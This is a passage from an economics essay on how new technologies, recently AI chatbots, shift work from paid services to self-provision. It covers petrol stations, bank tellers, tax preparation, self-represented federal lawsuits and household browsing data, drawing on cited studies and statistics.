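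Changes in cars also made attendants less useful while customers were learning to use the pump. Attendants used to check the oil, belts and water at each visit and often found something else to sell. Cars then began to need less frequent checks, and in the 1980s new models started to warn drivers about low oil.

### What drivers gained

In 1982, full-service petrol cost about 7 per cent more than self-service, or 11 cents a gallon at 1992 prices. A driver buying a typical 10.5 gallons therefore saved about $1.16 for roughly four minutes' work. That saving was equivalent to an untaxed wage of $17 an hour, more than twice what the average station worker earned.

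The driver also had to be at the station either way. The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas* cites research showing that full service takes no longer than self-service, although people expect it to. Drivers who switched to self-service therefore did more unpaid work but gave up little time. Because the extra time in the break-even formula is close to zero, self-service is worthwhile for almost anyone who doesn't mind standing at the pump.

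Stations seem to have lost more revenue than they saved in wages. Basker and her co-authors estimate that converting a pump to self-service saved about $1,680 a year in labour and lost between $5,740 and $10,740 in revenue. They suggest that full-service stations were charging extra to drivers who took little notice of price. The calculation leaves out the wages stations paid attendants for time spent waiting for cars.

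Oregon later provided a natural experiment when, from the start of 2018, it allowed self-service gasoline in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. In *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, Melo (2024) compared prices in those counties with prices in larger ones before and after the change, using daily prices that drivers reported to a mobile app. Melo found that allowing self-service lowered prices by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Melo put the saving at about $90 a year for a household with three drivers, and expected a larger one in cities, where wages are higher. The study does not estimate how many attendants lost their jobs. Oregon ended the rest of its ban in August 2023, after 72 years (Fortune, 2023).

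New Jersey still bans self-service petrol, and the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) puts the number of attendants there at about 7,000. The ban began in 1949, when petrol stations lobbied for it to stop a cheaper self-service competitor. In a 2022 poll, nearly three-quarters of the state's drivers opposed lifting it. Some people evidently like having someone else do even a four-minute job, but the poll doesn't show how many would keep paying for an attendant if they could choose a cheaper self-service pump. Where drivers had that choice, full service had almost disappeared by the early 1990s.

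### Home repair

Homeowners had always done some repairs, but after the Second World War cheap electric drills, paint rollers and water-based paints made the work easier for amateurs. American magazines were writing about a do-it-yourself craze by the early 1950s. More people also had a reason to do this work, because the share of American households that owned their homes rose from 44 per cent in 1940 to 62 per cent in 1960.

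The effects on the building trades varied. The U.S. Census Bureau changed its job definitions twice between 1950 and 1970, which makes the raw figures misleading. In those figures, the number of painters fell by 20 per cent, but the fall is only about 10 per cent if each decade's change is measured with a single definition. On the same basis, the number of carpenters fell by 8 per cent, while plumbers increased by 30 per cent and electricians by 45 per cent. The whole labour force grew by about 36 per cent, so the share who were painters or carpenters fell considerably, the share who were plumbers stayed roughly the same and the share who were electricians rose.

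This pattern is consistent with amateurs taking on painting and leaving wiring to professionals. An amateur can paint a bedroom tolerably well, and a streaky wall is easy to see and cheap to redo. Bad wiring can start a fire, and many places require a licensed electrician. But the counts include people who worked on new buildings, where methods were also changing. The number of plasterers fell by about half over the same 20 years, largely because builders switched to plasterboard. Hardly any of that fall was due to homeowners plastering their own walls. Spray guns could likewise explain some of the decline in painters, and factory-made joinery some of the decline in carpenters. Demand for electricians also rose as homes acquired more appliances.

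Much do-it-yourself home repair was probably work that people would not have paid for. A couple who enjoy decorating may repaint a room every three years, but would have hired a painter only every ten. The 13-hour rise in men's unpaid work that Ramey found includes cooking, shopping and child care as well as repairs and decorating, so it doesn't measure how much time do-it-yourself added or how much of that time replaced a tradesman's work.

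### Bank tellers

Services that deal mainly in information are closer to what chatbots offer. Banks began installing cash machines widely in the 1970s, and customers took over the withdrawals that had occupied much of a teller's day. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Over the same period, banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. These figures imply that the number of tellers in cities fell by only about 7 per cent. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling products and helping customers with other needs.

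A 1994 law allowed American banks to open branches across state lines, which would have encouraged them to add branches even without cash machines. Teller employment was stable after the machines arrived, but it had grown quickly before then. Census counts show that the number of tellers almost doubled in the 1960s, from about 135,000 to 254,000. If banks would otherwise have kept hiring as they grew, cash machines may have prevented many new jobs without causing many dismissals.

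The number of tellers then fell, from around 560,000 in 2010 to around 350,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mobile banking, unlike cash machines, left customers little reason to visit a branch. They carried out their transactions entirely by themselves but avoided travelling and queuing, so their unpaid time may well have fallen, as it did for the men in Becker's example who bought razors.

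### Travel agents and tax preparers

Travel agents lost business sooner. Before the web, an agent could look up fares and seats on a computer system that travellers couldn't use. Booking sites made that information available to everyone. The number of American travel agents fell 40 per cent, from about 124,000 in 2000 to 74,000 in 2014.

The websites were only partly responsible. Airlines had paid agents a commission on each ticket, so travellers rarely paid agents directly. The airlines began to cap these commissions in 1995 and had largely stopped paying them by 2002, after which many agents charged their customers a fee. The attacks of September 2001 also reduced travel for a time. But the websites allowed airlines to do without agents. The remaining agents concentrated on cruises, business travel and complicated holidays, where travellers have more to arrange and more to lose from a mistake.

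Tax software had a much weaker effect on paid work. By the 1990s, programs such as TurboTax were widely used to do the arithmetic and choose the forms. Yet paid preparers completed about 56 per cent of American individual returns for the 2011 tax year, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Byrne and colleagues noted that the software allowed some people to stop hiring a preparer. Many other users had previously filled in the forms by hand, so the software saved them time without taking clients from preparers. Preparers used similar software themselves and could finish simple returns more quickly.

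Tax software also left some of the hardest parts to the customer, such as working out whether a room at home qualified as an office. Booking a flight required no such judgement. Travellers usually notice a wrong date on a ticket before departure, but a wrong answer on a tax return can lead to a penalty years later. Better calculation also did little for people who went to preparers to get a refund faster or because they disliked the paperwork.

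### Why some paid work survived

Paid work shrank most where customers took over everything the worker could sell. A laundress had little else to offer a family with a washing machine. Lift operators also had little else to offer once passengers could press the buttons themselves, and census counts of them fell from about 97,000 in 1950 to 37,000 in 1970. Barbers lost shaving but, as Coyle notes, switched to haircuts. Travel agents kept the complicated trips. Petrol stations and banks could sell other things to customers who still came in, though for banks this lasted only until people no longer needed to visit.

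By this reasoning, a company that sells only simple wills is in a similar position to the laundress. A solicitor who also handles house sales and disputed estates is better placed, unless AI takes over that work too. Employment figures can be misleading because, as with the petrol stations, a business can grow while its original workers lose their jobs.

Paid workers may also lose business to another paid supplier before customers start doing the work themselves. Commercial laundries had displaced many laundresses by 1930, when large numbers of families were still sending out their washing. Online companies that use AI to sell cheap wills and tax returns could do the same to high-street firms. A solicitor's loss of clients would then look like a shift to self-provision, even though the clients were still buying the service.

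How quickly paid services declined depended partly on what households had to buy. A washing machine was expensive and worked best with electricity and running water, so the decline of paid laundry took half a century. Travel websites needed only a computer, which many people already owned, and two-fifths of travel agent jobs disappeared in 14 years. AI is much closer to travel websites in this respect, since most people can already use a chatbot on their phone. It also has far more uses than any of the earlier technologies.

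AI does little physical work for households, however, which seriously limits its use in home repair. The paint roller and the electric drill spread because they made the work easier. Advice from a chatbot is more likely to save some people a diagnostic visit than to put plumbers out of work.

In law and tax, where knowledge is most of the service, tax software is a closer precedent than the washing machine. Preparers kept more than half of American returns partly because the software couldn't explain its questions in terms of the customer's own life or notice what the customer had left out. Chatbots can do the first and sometimes the second, so the preparers' past success is weak evidence that they will keep their clients. Bank tellers' jobs likewise survived the cash machine, which did part of their work, but declined when customers could do nearly all of their banking without a branch.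 A chatbot that drafts a tax return for the customer to check and file is like the cash machine, while an agent that reliably completes and files the return would be closer to mobile banking.

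## Are people buying fewer services, or doing things they never bought?

Paid preparers still prepared more than half of American tax returns during the decades when tax software spread, so a popular tool doesn't necessarily stop people from paying for help. Similarly, the number of people who ask a chatbot about a lawsuit or a tax return doesn't show how many would otherwise have hired someone.

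Suppose 1,000 tenants use a chatbot to write to landlords who have kept their deposits. Without it, 100 would have paid a solicitor for the letter, 500 would have written it unaided and 400 would have let the matter drop. If 40 of the other 900 learn from the chatbot that they have a bigger claim and hire a solicitor, solicitors lose 100 clients and gain 40, a net loss of 60. Only the 100 tenants who would have paid for the letter are engaged in replacing self-provision. AI changes how the 500 write their letters, but they would not have paid for them anyway.

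The most reliable way to find out whether a chatbot replaces a purchase is to give one to people chosen at random and compare what they buy with what others buy. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, did this with American households that could appeal against their property tax, either on their own or through an agent. Of those offered the chatbot, 78 per cent started a conversation with it. Access raised the share who appealed without an agent from 41.4 to 50.5 per cent. Because access was random, the chatbot must have caused the rise.

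Even this result doesn't show how many of the extra appeals would otherwise have gone through agents. If appeals through agents fell by the same 9.1 percentage points, the chatbot only replaced agents. If they didn't fall, all the extra appeals came from households that would not otherwise have appealed. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households, so free help may do least for some of the people most likely to go without a professional.

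Few services have an experiment like this, but courts and tax authorities record whether people had professional help. Researchers can therefore compare cases with and without that help, before and after chatbots arrived.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

American courts call people who act without a lawyer pro se litigants. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted them in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from the 2005 to 2026 fiscal years, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The share of cases with a pro se litigant stayed near 11 per cent until 2023, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

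Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* uses about 2.8 million filings from 2008 to 2025 to compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The share of cases brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent, and reached 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year afterwards. The two studies draw on the same federal database, so their agreement helps check the methods more than it adds independent evidence.

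The pattern of the increase is consistent with AI helping people write documents. Shah and Levy grouped types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where this was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved where it was rare, such as patents and product liability. Courts publish standard complaint forms for many of the types where self-representation was common. The increase was also too widespread for a local explanation, since the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022 in all but six states.

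AI-generated text also appears in the complaints themselves. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial detector of AI text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and has too few by self-represented plaintiffs, so it doesn't give the rate for that group.

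Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints, all from self-represented plaintiffs and only in civil rights cases and a broad category of other federal statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was and how many words typical of AI it contained. After subtracting the share that would have scored as highly before ChatGPT, the estimate for AI-style drafting was 13.9 per cent of complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 per cent of those on court forms. By comparison, filings above the earlier average made up about 35 per cent of all self-represented filings after ChatGPT's release. Visible AI drafting therefore accounts for less than half of the increase, although the method misses people who used a chatbot for research or advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

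Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objects that people now use AI to write everything, so AI text in a complaint doesn't show that the plaintiff would otherwise have stayed out of court. He also mentions rising consumer debt, and notes that self-represented filings grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But the 2025 count was 79 per cent above its long-run average, and the self-represented share of cases hardly moved during that recession. Economic hardship may have contributed, but AI is the more likely main cause.

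### Would these plaintiffs have hired a lawyer?

If the new plaintiffs had mostly abandoned lawyers, filings by lawyers should have fallen. Shah and Levy describe those filings as essentially flat. Cohen-Sasson finds a small decline, from an average of 31,654 a quarter before ChatGPT to 30,637 afterwards, while filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 4,152 to 6,423. Even if the whole decline came from plaintiffs who filed alone instead of using a lawyer, it would explain only 45 per cent of the increase in filings without lawyers.

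That calculation assumes that lawyers' filings would otherwise have stayed level. Lawyers file so many more cases than self-represented plaintiffs that a slight change in their trend would alter the answer completely. If their filings would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent, the shortfall would be about 2,280 cases a quarter, as large as the whole increase in self-representation. Shah and Levy acknowledge that some plaintiffs may have dropped their lawyers while others hired one for the first time, leaving the number of cases filed by lawyers unchanged.

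The figures by type of case suggest that people filing without lawyers are adding cases rather than replacing lawyers. In civil rights, filings with and without lawyers both rose. In the broad statutory category, lawyers' filings fell, but the decline began before ChatGPT. Defendants can't avoid a case by deciding not to sue, so they are more likely to be acting alone instead of hiring a lawyer. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, while those in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer almost doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. The defendant figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because many federal defendants are government bodies or companies, which must have a lawyer.

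Other evidence is ambiguous. Cohen-Sasson found that 79 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints came from first-time filers, compared with 70 per cent of the others. But the sample includes only complaints filed without a lawyer, so someone who had always hired one before would also count as a first-time filer. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a waiver of court fees fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent, so the new plaintiffs were somewhat better off on average. A few might have been able to afford a lawyer, although a lawsuit costs far more than the $405 federal filing fee.

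Shah and Levy's model, like Zhang and colleagues', implies that lawyers lose mainly the clients for whom hiring one was barely worthwhile. The number of these clients depends on the type of case.

Some people do the work themselves because no one will sell them the service. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, and none took the case. He and his son then drafted the complaints with AI, and partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed. Zhong could afford a lawyer and might well have paid for one, but he couldn't find one, so his suits are additional self-provision and did not replace a purchase.

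Lawyers who are paid only when they win have good reason to refuse weak claims, so the outcomes of the new suits give another hint about whether lawyers would have taken them. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints that had ended and 53.6 per cent of the others, though the flagged ones cited more law. Too few plaintiffs in either group won a judgment for the difference in win rates to mean much. Claims that lawyers would have turned down may be more common among the flagged complaints, but chatbots may also spoil good claims. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently written with AI. The court then threw out the case, though Tyminski thought a lawyer could have won something from it.

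Across all self-represented plaintiffs, Shah and Levy found little change in results among cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent before AI and 63 per cent afterwards, and the share that settled rose from roughly 20 to 23 per cent. With twice as many cases ending, the number of settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. More people therefore got something from suing, even though the chance of winning a judgment remained below 1 per cent.

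Most of the new suits are probably ones that people would not otherwise have hired a lawyer to file. Civil rights suits grew on both sides, and lawyers' filings show no clear break, but a substantial minority of the new filers might still have hired someone. Federal lawsuits are also an unusual legal service. Most people are far more likely to need a will or a tenancy agreement, and no public register records who drafted those.

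### More work for the other side

The number of suits brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose by about 19,500 a year, and the defendants in nearly all of them had lawyers or would have needed one to respond. Some suits ended before any defendant answered, including 48 per cent of the finished AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample. The paid work created is therefore much less than 19,500 full defences.

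The cases that continued became busier. Shah and Levy counted entries on the docket, the court's running list of filings, orders and hearings. By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. With more cases and more entries in each, total entries per court rose by 158 per cent. The average also rose in cases where nobody represented themselves, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, probably because lawyers also use AI to draft.

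*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written from the defence's point of view, says that courts and defence firms bear the cost of lawsuits people bring themselves with AI. But a defence firm that bills by the hour also earns money from them. Its client pays more for a service it never wanted, which may raise GDP if the client is a household or a government. If the client is a company, the fee is an intermediate cost. Judges have also had to deal with improper use of AI in court documents. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database that recorded 52 rulings on such use in February 2026, up from two a year earlier.

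State courts may see larger effects, because they handle over 90 per cent of American civil litigation and their procedures are simpler. In an estimated three-quarters of state civil cases, at least one party already lacks a lawyer. AI would therefore replace fewer paid lawyers there, but many more people could use it to contest a debt claim or an eviction that they would once have lost by not responding.

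### Millions of tax questions, few lost clients

Tax filing is a clearer test than lawsuits because most adults have to file whether or not they have help. A chatbot can do little to increase the number of returns, but it can change who prepares them and how.

The IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) compare returns received by 24 April with those received by the same point in 2025.

| Returns received | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
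|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic, from tax professionals | 73,460,000 | 73,898,000 | +0.6% |
| Electronic, self-prepared | 64,099,000 | 65,323,000 | +1.9% |
| All returns, including paper | 142,566,000 | 142,225,000 | −0.2% |

The self-prepared share of electronic tax returns rose from 46.6 to 46.9 per cent. If professionals had kept their 2025 share, they would have filed about 450,000 more returns, or 0.6 per cent of their total.

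Even that small shift may not be real. Subtracting electronic returns from all returns leaves about 5 million paper returns in 2025 and 3 million in 2026. Most paid preparers have to file electronically, so the paper returns probably came mainly from people who did their own. Some of these people may have switched to electronic filing, which would raise the number of self-prepared electronic returns without any preparer losing a client. If all the paper returns were self-prepared, the self-prepared share of all returns fell from 48.5 to 48.0 per cent.

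The results also depend on when in the filing season returns are counted. IRS figures to 6 March suggested the start of a shift away from preparers, with professionals' electronic returns down 2.0 per cent and self-prepared ones up 1.8 per cent. Seven weeks later, the professionals had more than caught up. The April count still omits people who asked for more time and file in the autumn, many of whom have complicated affairs and use an accountant.

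Meanwhile, use of AI grew quickly. Government Technology's *How often did Americans turn to AI for help with their taxes* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that tax queries to ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 were four times as numerous as a year before. Surveys disagree about how many people were involved:

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center, March 2026, 1,200 people who had filed | 19% used AI to help prepare the return, 11% for the first time |
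| Qlik, late February, 2,001 people | 11% of those required to file had used AI for tax help or planned to |
| Invoice Home, 2026 | 37% would consider trusting AI over hiring a professional, down from 43% |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) asked people about a return they had finished. The Qlik survey, reported in MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist*, was taken earlier in the season and included plans to use AI. Invoice Home measured willingness instead of behaviour, and The Tax Adviser's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026) reports that this willingness fell in every generation. People can try AI for their taxes and still become less inclined to rely on it alone. In the Qlik survey, 40 per cent said they would never give an AI tool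 personal or financial information, and it can't prepare much of a return without that.

If the Bipartisan Policy Center's result holds for all 142 million returns, about 27 million people used AI, including some 16 million new users. Professionals might have lost 450,000 returns. If AI caused that entire shift, they had a net loss of fewer than three clients for every 100 new users. The number of clients who left could be higher, since new clients may have replaced some of them.

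Nearly half of tax filers had no paid preparer to replace with AI. About 30 per cent of the tax queries OpenAI analysed were about forms and how to use tax software. These questions come mostly from people who already do their own returns. For them, a chatbot replaces a web search, a call to a helpline or a guess. They still buy the software because they need it to submit their returns.

Other people use AI alongside an accountant. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* (2026) describes a man in the San Francisco area who had Claude Code sort his tax documents into a spreadsheet for his accountant. Customers like him do extra work, or at least better work, and the accountant may spend less time on the return. They still pay the accountant, and the IRS still counts the return as professionally prepared. Clients who ask a chatbot to look for missed deductions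 in a finished return also still pay the accountant, and they get an additional check.

### What the tax companies sold

The accounts of the two biggest American tax brands don't suggest that customers are giving up human help. Intuit makes TurboTax, the leading do-it-yourself program, and also sells TurboTax Live, in which a human expert advises the customer or prepares the whole return. In May 2026 Intuit expected Live to gain 38 per cent more customers over its financial year and to bring in more than half of TurboTax revenue, according to Insider Monkey's *Intuit Inc. (NASDAQ:INTU) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

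Intuit lost customers at the cheap end of its do-it-yourself tax business, among people earning less than $50,000. Quartz reported a projected 2 per cent fall in TurboTax's total online returns, although Intuit expected the number of paying users to rise by 2 per cent. Sasan Goodarzi, Intuit's chief executive, said it had lost on price to competitors that also charge, and that "none of this has anything to do with AI". He had good reason to reassure investors who feared that AI was to blame, but his explanation fits the IRS figures, which show that self-prepared returns kept growing. A free chatbot that couldn't submit a return was also a poor substitute for tax software. Fortune (2026) reported that by August Goodarzi was still "personally dissatisfied" with do-it-yourself tax.

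H&R Block relies more on staffed offices. Its revenue rose by 4.9 per cent to $3.95 billion in the year to June 2026, chiefly because of higher average charges and more returns at the offices it owns, according to H&R Block's *FY26 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026). It also spent more on preparers' wages because they prepared more returns. The company held its share of the market for assisted returns, after two years in which it had lost share more and more slowly. Customers of its do-it-yourself product used its AI assistant nearly twice as much as the year before, so AI use and sales of human help both grew.

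These results provide little evidence about the many independent accountants whose clients both companies hope to win. TurboTax Live's growth could come from people who used to do their own taxes, which would mean work is moving into the market, or from clients of local accountants. If someone pays a Live expert for advice but submits the return personally, the IRS figures may still count that return as self-prepared, which would make self-provision look more common than it is.

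The 2026 tax season was an early test. AI can now write programs that calculate taxes, and if companies turn these into a cheap service that also files the return, people's habits with TurboTax may not predict well what they will buy.

### Visits to the doctor

Frey's figures on health questions to ChatGPT don't show how many of those questions replaced a visit to the doctor. Someone who asks about a rash might otherwise have made an appointment, called a nurse, searched the web or just worried about it. They might also have just seen a doctor and want the diagnosis explained, or they might decide to make an appointment because of ChatGPT's answer.

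If researchers ask users whether they skipped a visit, the answers are hard to interpret. Some people may count a visit they considered but would never have made. Others may only have postponed one. A patient who stays at home in March because a chatbot's answer was reassuring, then goes to an emergency department in May, has replaced a cheap visit with an expensive one.

Total visits can also be misleading, because many doctors have more patients than they can see. Suppose a practice offers 100 appointments a week and 130 people want one. If 20 of them settle for a chatbot's advice instead, the practice still sees 100 patients and the queue shrinks from 30 to 10. Twenty people have replaced an appointment with self-provision, but neither the doctor's income nor measured output falls. The gain goes to patients who would otherwise have waited. Purchases would fall only where doctors already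 have spare time, or once so many patients had left the queue that some appointments went unfilled.

Insurance also makes cost matter less in medicine than in law. Someone who pays $20 for a $150 consultation has less reason to avoid it than someone who pays the full price. In Britain, most patients pay nothing to see a doctor, so avoiding a visit mainly saves them the journey and the wait. A convincing study would give a random group of people access to a chatbot and follow their medical records long enough to capture delayed visits, including those to emergency departments and pharmacies.

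### Tutors and homework answers

Homework help is one of the clearest cases of a business losing customers to chatbots. Chegg, an American company, sold students subscriptions to worked answers. In May 2023 it told investors that ChatGPT was reducing its growth in new customers. In October 2025 it said it would cut about 45 per cent of its staff, blaming AI and a drop in visitors from Google. The two causes overlap, since Google had begun using AI to answer more questions itself.

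Chegg was unusually exposed to AI because a chatbot supplies almost exactly what it sold, immediately and often free, and students need no licence or special skill to use one. Chegg was more like the laundress than the travel agent, because it had little else to offer once its customers had chatbots. Even so, its lost subscriptions could account for only a small part of students' use of AI, because most students never paid for homework answers.

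Parents pay a private tutor for explanations, but also for a fixed hour of work each week, someone who notices what the child has misunderstood, and preparation for a particular exam. A chatbot can explain quadratic equations at any hour, but only if the teenager decides to ask. Families who already have a tutor may use a chatbot between lessons, and the tutor might then spend the hour on harder material. Families who could never afford a tutor get some of the benefit without reducing any tutor's income.

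Spending on tutoring would be hard to interpret even with complete figures. Governments in England and the United States paid for large catch-up programmes after the pandemic, and much of that money ended in 2024. A fall in tutors' work since then could reflect the end of those programmes rather than competition from chatbots. Families' own purchases are a better measure, especially if researchers can compare subjects that chatbots handle well with services chatbots can't provide, such as supervised violin practice.

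### The evidence by service

| Service | Evidence of replacement | Evidence of addition | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lawsuits | Lawyers' filings slightly lower in *The New Pro Se*; a smaller share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers | Self-represented filings up by more than half; filings with lawyers also up in civil rights | How many plaintiffs would have hired a lawyer, and whether lawyers' filings would have grown |
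| Property tax appeals | Possible, if appeals through agents fell | Appeals without an agent up 9.1 points with a chatbot | How the increase divides between former users of agents and households that would not have appealed |
| Tax returns | Self-prepared share of electronic returns up 0.3 points, perhaps because of a move from paper | More questions and checks on returns that people had to file anyway | Who prepared the returns filed after April, and how many clients changed preparer |
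| Visits to the doctor | Plausible for minor complaints | Plausible where a chatbot advises a visit or explains one | Whether users make fewer visits over several months, and who takes the free appointments |
| Homework answers | Chegg's loss of customers | Use by students who never subscribed | How much of Chegg's decline came from lost Google traffic |
| Private tutoring | Plausible where families want only explanations | Use between lessons and by families without a tutor | Whether families' own spending has changed since public programmes ended |

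## Does AI save households time, and what is that worth?

Purchase records can show whether people have stopped paying for a service, but not how long they spend doing the work themselves. Frey expects AI to lead customers to spend more hours on unpaid work. But AI could also save them time on chores they have always done, such as comparing prices or filling in forms.

### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

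*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It studies browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households let the research company Comscore log which sites they visited and for how long, in return for free software and similar rewards. Blank and colleagues used a language model to sort 160,000 websites by purpose. Search engines, shops, job boards and schools' teaching platforms counted as productive, Facebook and sports sites as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

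By the end of 2024, 16.3 per cent of the households had used ChatGPT on these computers. Between 2022 and 2024, the users' productive browsing rose by about 71 per cent relative to similar households that had not used it, and their leisure browsing by about 48 per cent. People may turn to ChatGPT because they already have more to do. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, might use it to write cover letters and also spend more time on job boards. The increases therefore appear to support Frey, but ChatGPT may not have caused them.

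To deal with this problem, Blank and colleagues used an instrument, which is something that makes a household more likely to use ChatGPT but should not affect its later browsing in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a household's 2021 browsing time spent on sites whose main uses ChatGPT could largely take over, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. Households with a higher share were more likely to try ChatGPT after its release. The main comparison covered 42,886 households in 2022 and 2024, and adjusted for income, age, region and the general topics they browsed.

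Estimated this way, using ChatGPT left time on productive sites almost unchanged, even counting time on ChatGPT itself, but multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 (a rise of 151 log points, or *e*^1.51).

Total browsing on home computers rose about 3.5 times and productive browsing did not fall, so those seven extra hours must have come from something the data don't cover, such as television, phones, sleep or offline chores. A family that started watching films on a laptop instead of a television would have gained no leisure.

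### How the model turns time into efficiency

Blank and colleagues infer a gain in efficiency because leisure browsing rose and productive browsing did not. They first used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to estimate what households normally do with extra time online. When total browsing rises by 10 per cent, productive browsing rises by about 9.3 per cent and leisure browsing by about 13.7 per cent, a ratio of about 0.68.

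Since leisure browsing rose by 151 log points, productive browsing should have risen by about 102, but it rose by only 1. In the model, the missing 101 log points are due to ChatGPT, which let people finish productive tasks in less time. This implies that ChatGPT multiplied the efficiency of productive browsing by about 2.76 (*e* to the power 1.01), an increase of 176 per cent. That is the top of the range that Blank and colleagues prefer. The bottom, 76 per cent, assumes that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much.

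They interpret the range as roughly a doubling of efficiency and compare it with workplace experiments, in which AI typically improved performance by 25 to 56 per cent. But the percentages do not measure how much more people got done in an hour. People who become faster at a task often do more of it, so their time falls by less than their speed rises. In the model's simplest version,

(1 − *η*) ln(1 + *δ*) = 1.01

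where *δ* is the gain in efficiency and *η* reflects how far people respond to greater speed by doing more. The 176 per cent describes the whole left side of the equation, after the gain has shrunk by the factor 1 − *η*. With the middle value that Blank and colleagues chose, *η* is about 0.84. Solving for *δ* then gives a gain of about 500 times at the top of the range and about 30 times at the bottom.

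People did not become 500 times as efficient at shopping or homework, so the 176 per cent is safer to read as a measure of time. ChatGPT users spent about 64 per cent less time on productive sites than the model predicts for people whose leisure browsing had grown so much. This estimate still depends on the 4.5-fold increase in leisure browsing being right.

### How reliable is the estimate?

The 4.5-fold increase comes from dividing one small difference by another. Households whose 2021 browsing overlapped one standard deviation more with ChatGPT's abilities were 2.5 percentage points more likely to use it, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 per cent more. The method attributes the entire 4 per cent to the extra 2.5 users in every 100 households, which implies a large change for each of them. If half of the 4 per cent had some other cause, the estimated increase would be about 2.1-fold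 instead of 4.5-fold.

Other causes are plausible. Some of the sites that overlapped most with ChatGPT were for schoolwork, and a teenager who left school between 2021 and 2024 might have replaced homework with games anyway. Controlling for the topics households browsed should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Google also began answering more questions with AI, which would have affected the same households even if they never opened ChatGPT. However, the households more likely to adopt ChatGPT showed no unusual change in browsing in the year before its release, which supports the instrument. The difference in leisure also appeared mainly in 2024, when ChatGPT use was growing fastest.

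The browsing data don't cover phones, which could also inflate the estimate. In surveys from late 2024 that Blank and colleagues cite, about a third of Americans had used generative AI outside work, twice the share of households recorded as ChatGPT users in the browsing data. If there were two users for each one recorded, and the instrument predicted both equally well, the method would attribute the combined effect on two households to one. Correcting for this would again reduce the increase to about 2.1 times.

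The margins of error are also wide. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for leisure browsing of about 1.1 to 18.5 times its earlier level. For productive browsing, the interval runs from a fall of about 60 per cent to almost a tripling, so a large increase remains possible. Estimates for smaller groups are even harder to believe. They imply a 93-fold increase in leisure browsing among low-income households and a tenfold increase in productive browsing among older ones. The shift towards leisure is more believable, since its share of browsing time rose by 26 to 41 percentage points in every income group.

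Much of what people did with ChatGPT was also unlike the work they might pay a lawyer or an accountant to do. In the half-hours when households used it, they spent 80 per cent of their browsing time on productive sites. They spent more time than non-users on Google, teaching platforms, the design site Canva and the job site Indeed. Most people had always done their own homework and job applications, so doing them faster takes no business from professionals.

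Total productive time could stay flat even if some households spend more time because they start preparing their own tax returns and others spend less because they finish their usual searches faster. Blank and colleagues can't separate these changes because they have no data on purchases. They also can't observe offline work, such as the hour a homeowner spends fixing a boiler after ChatGPT has explained how.

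The study therefore doesn't clearly support Frey's prediction of more chores, but it is too imprecise to reject it. Blank offers two readings in *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Blank works. The hopeful one is that people may be getting through tedious tasks faster, and the gloomy one is that they don't seem to be using the spare time to learn new skills.

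### Why questions are not hours saved

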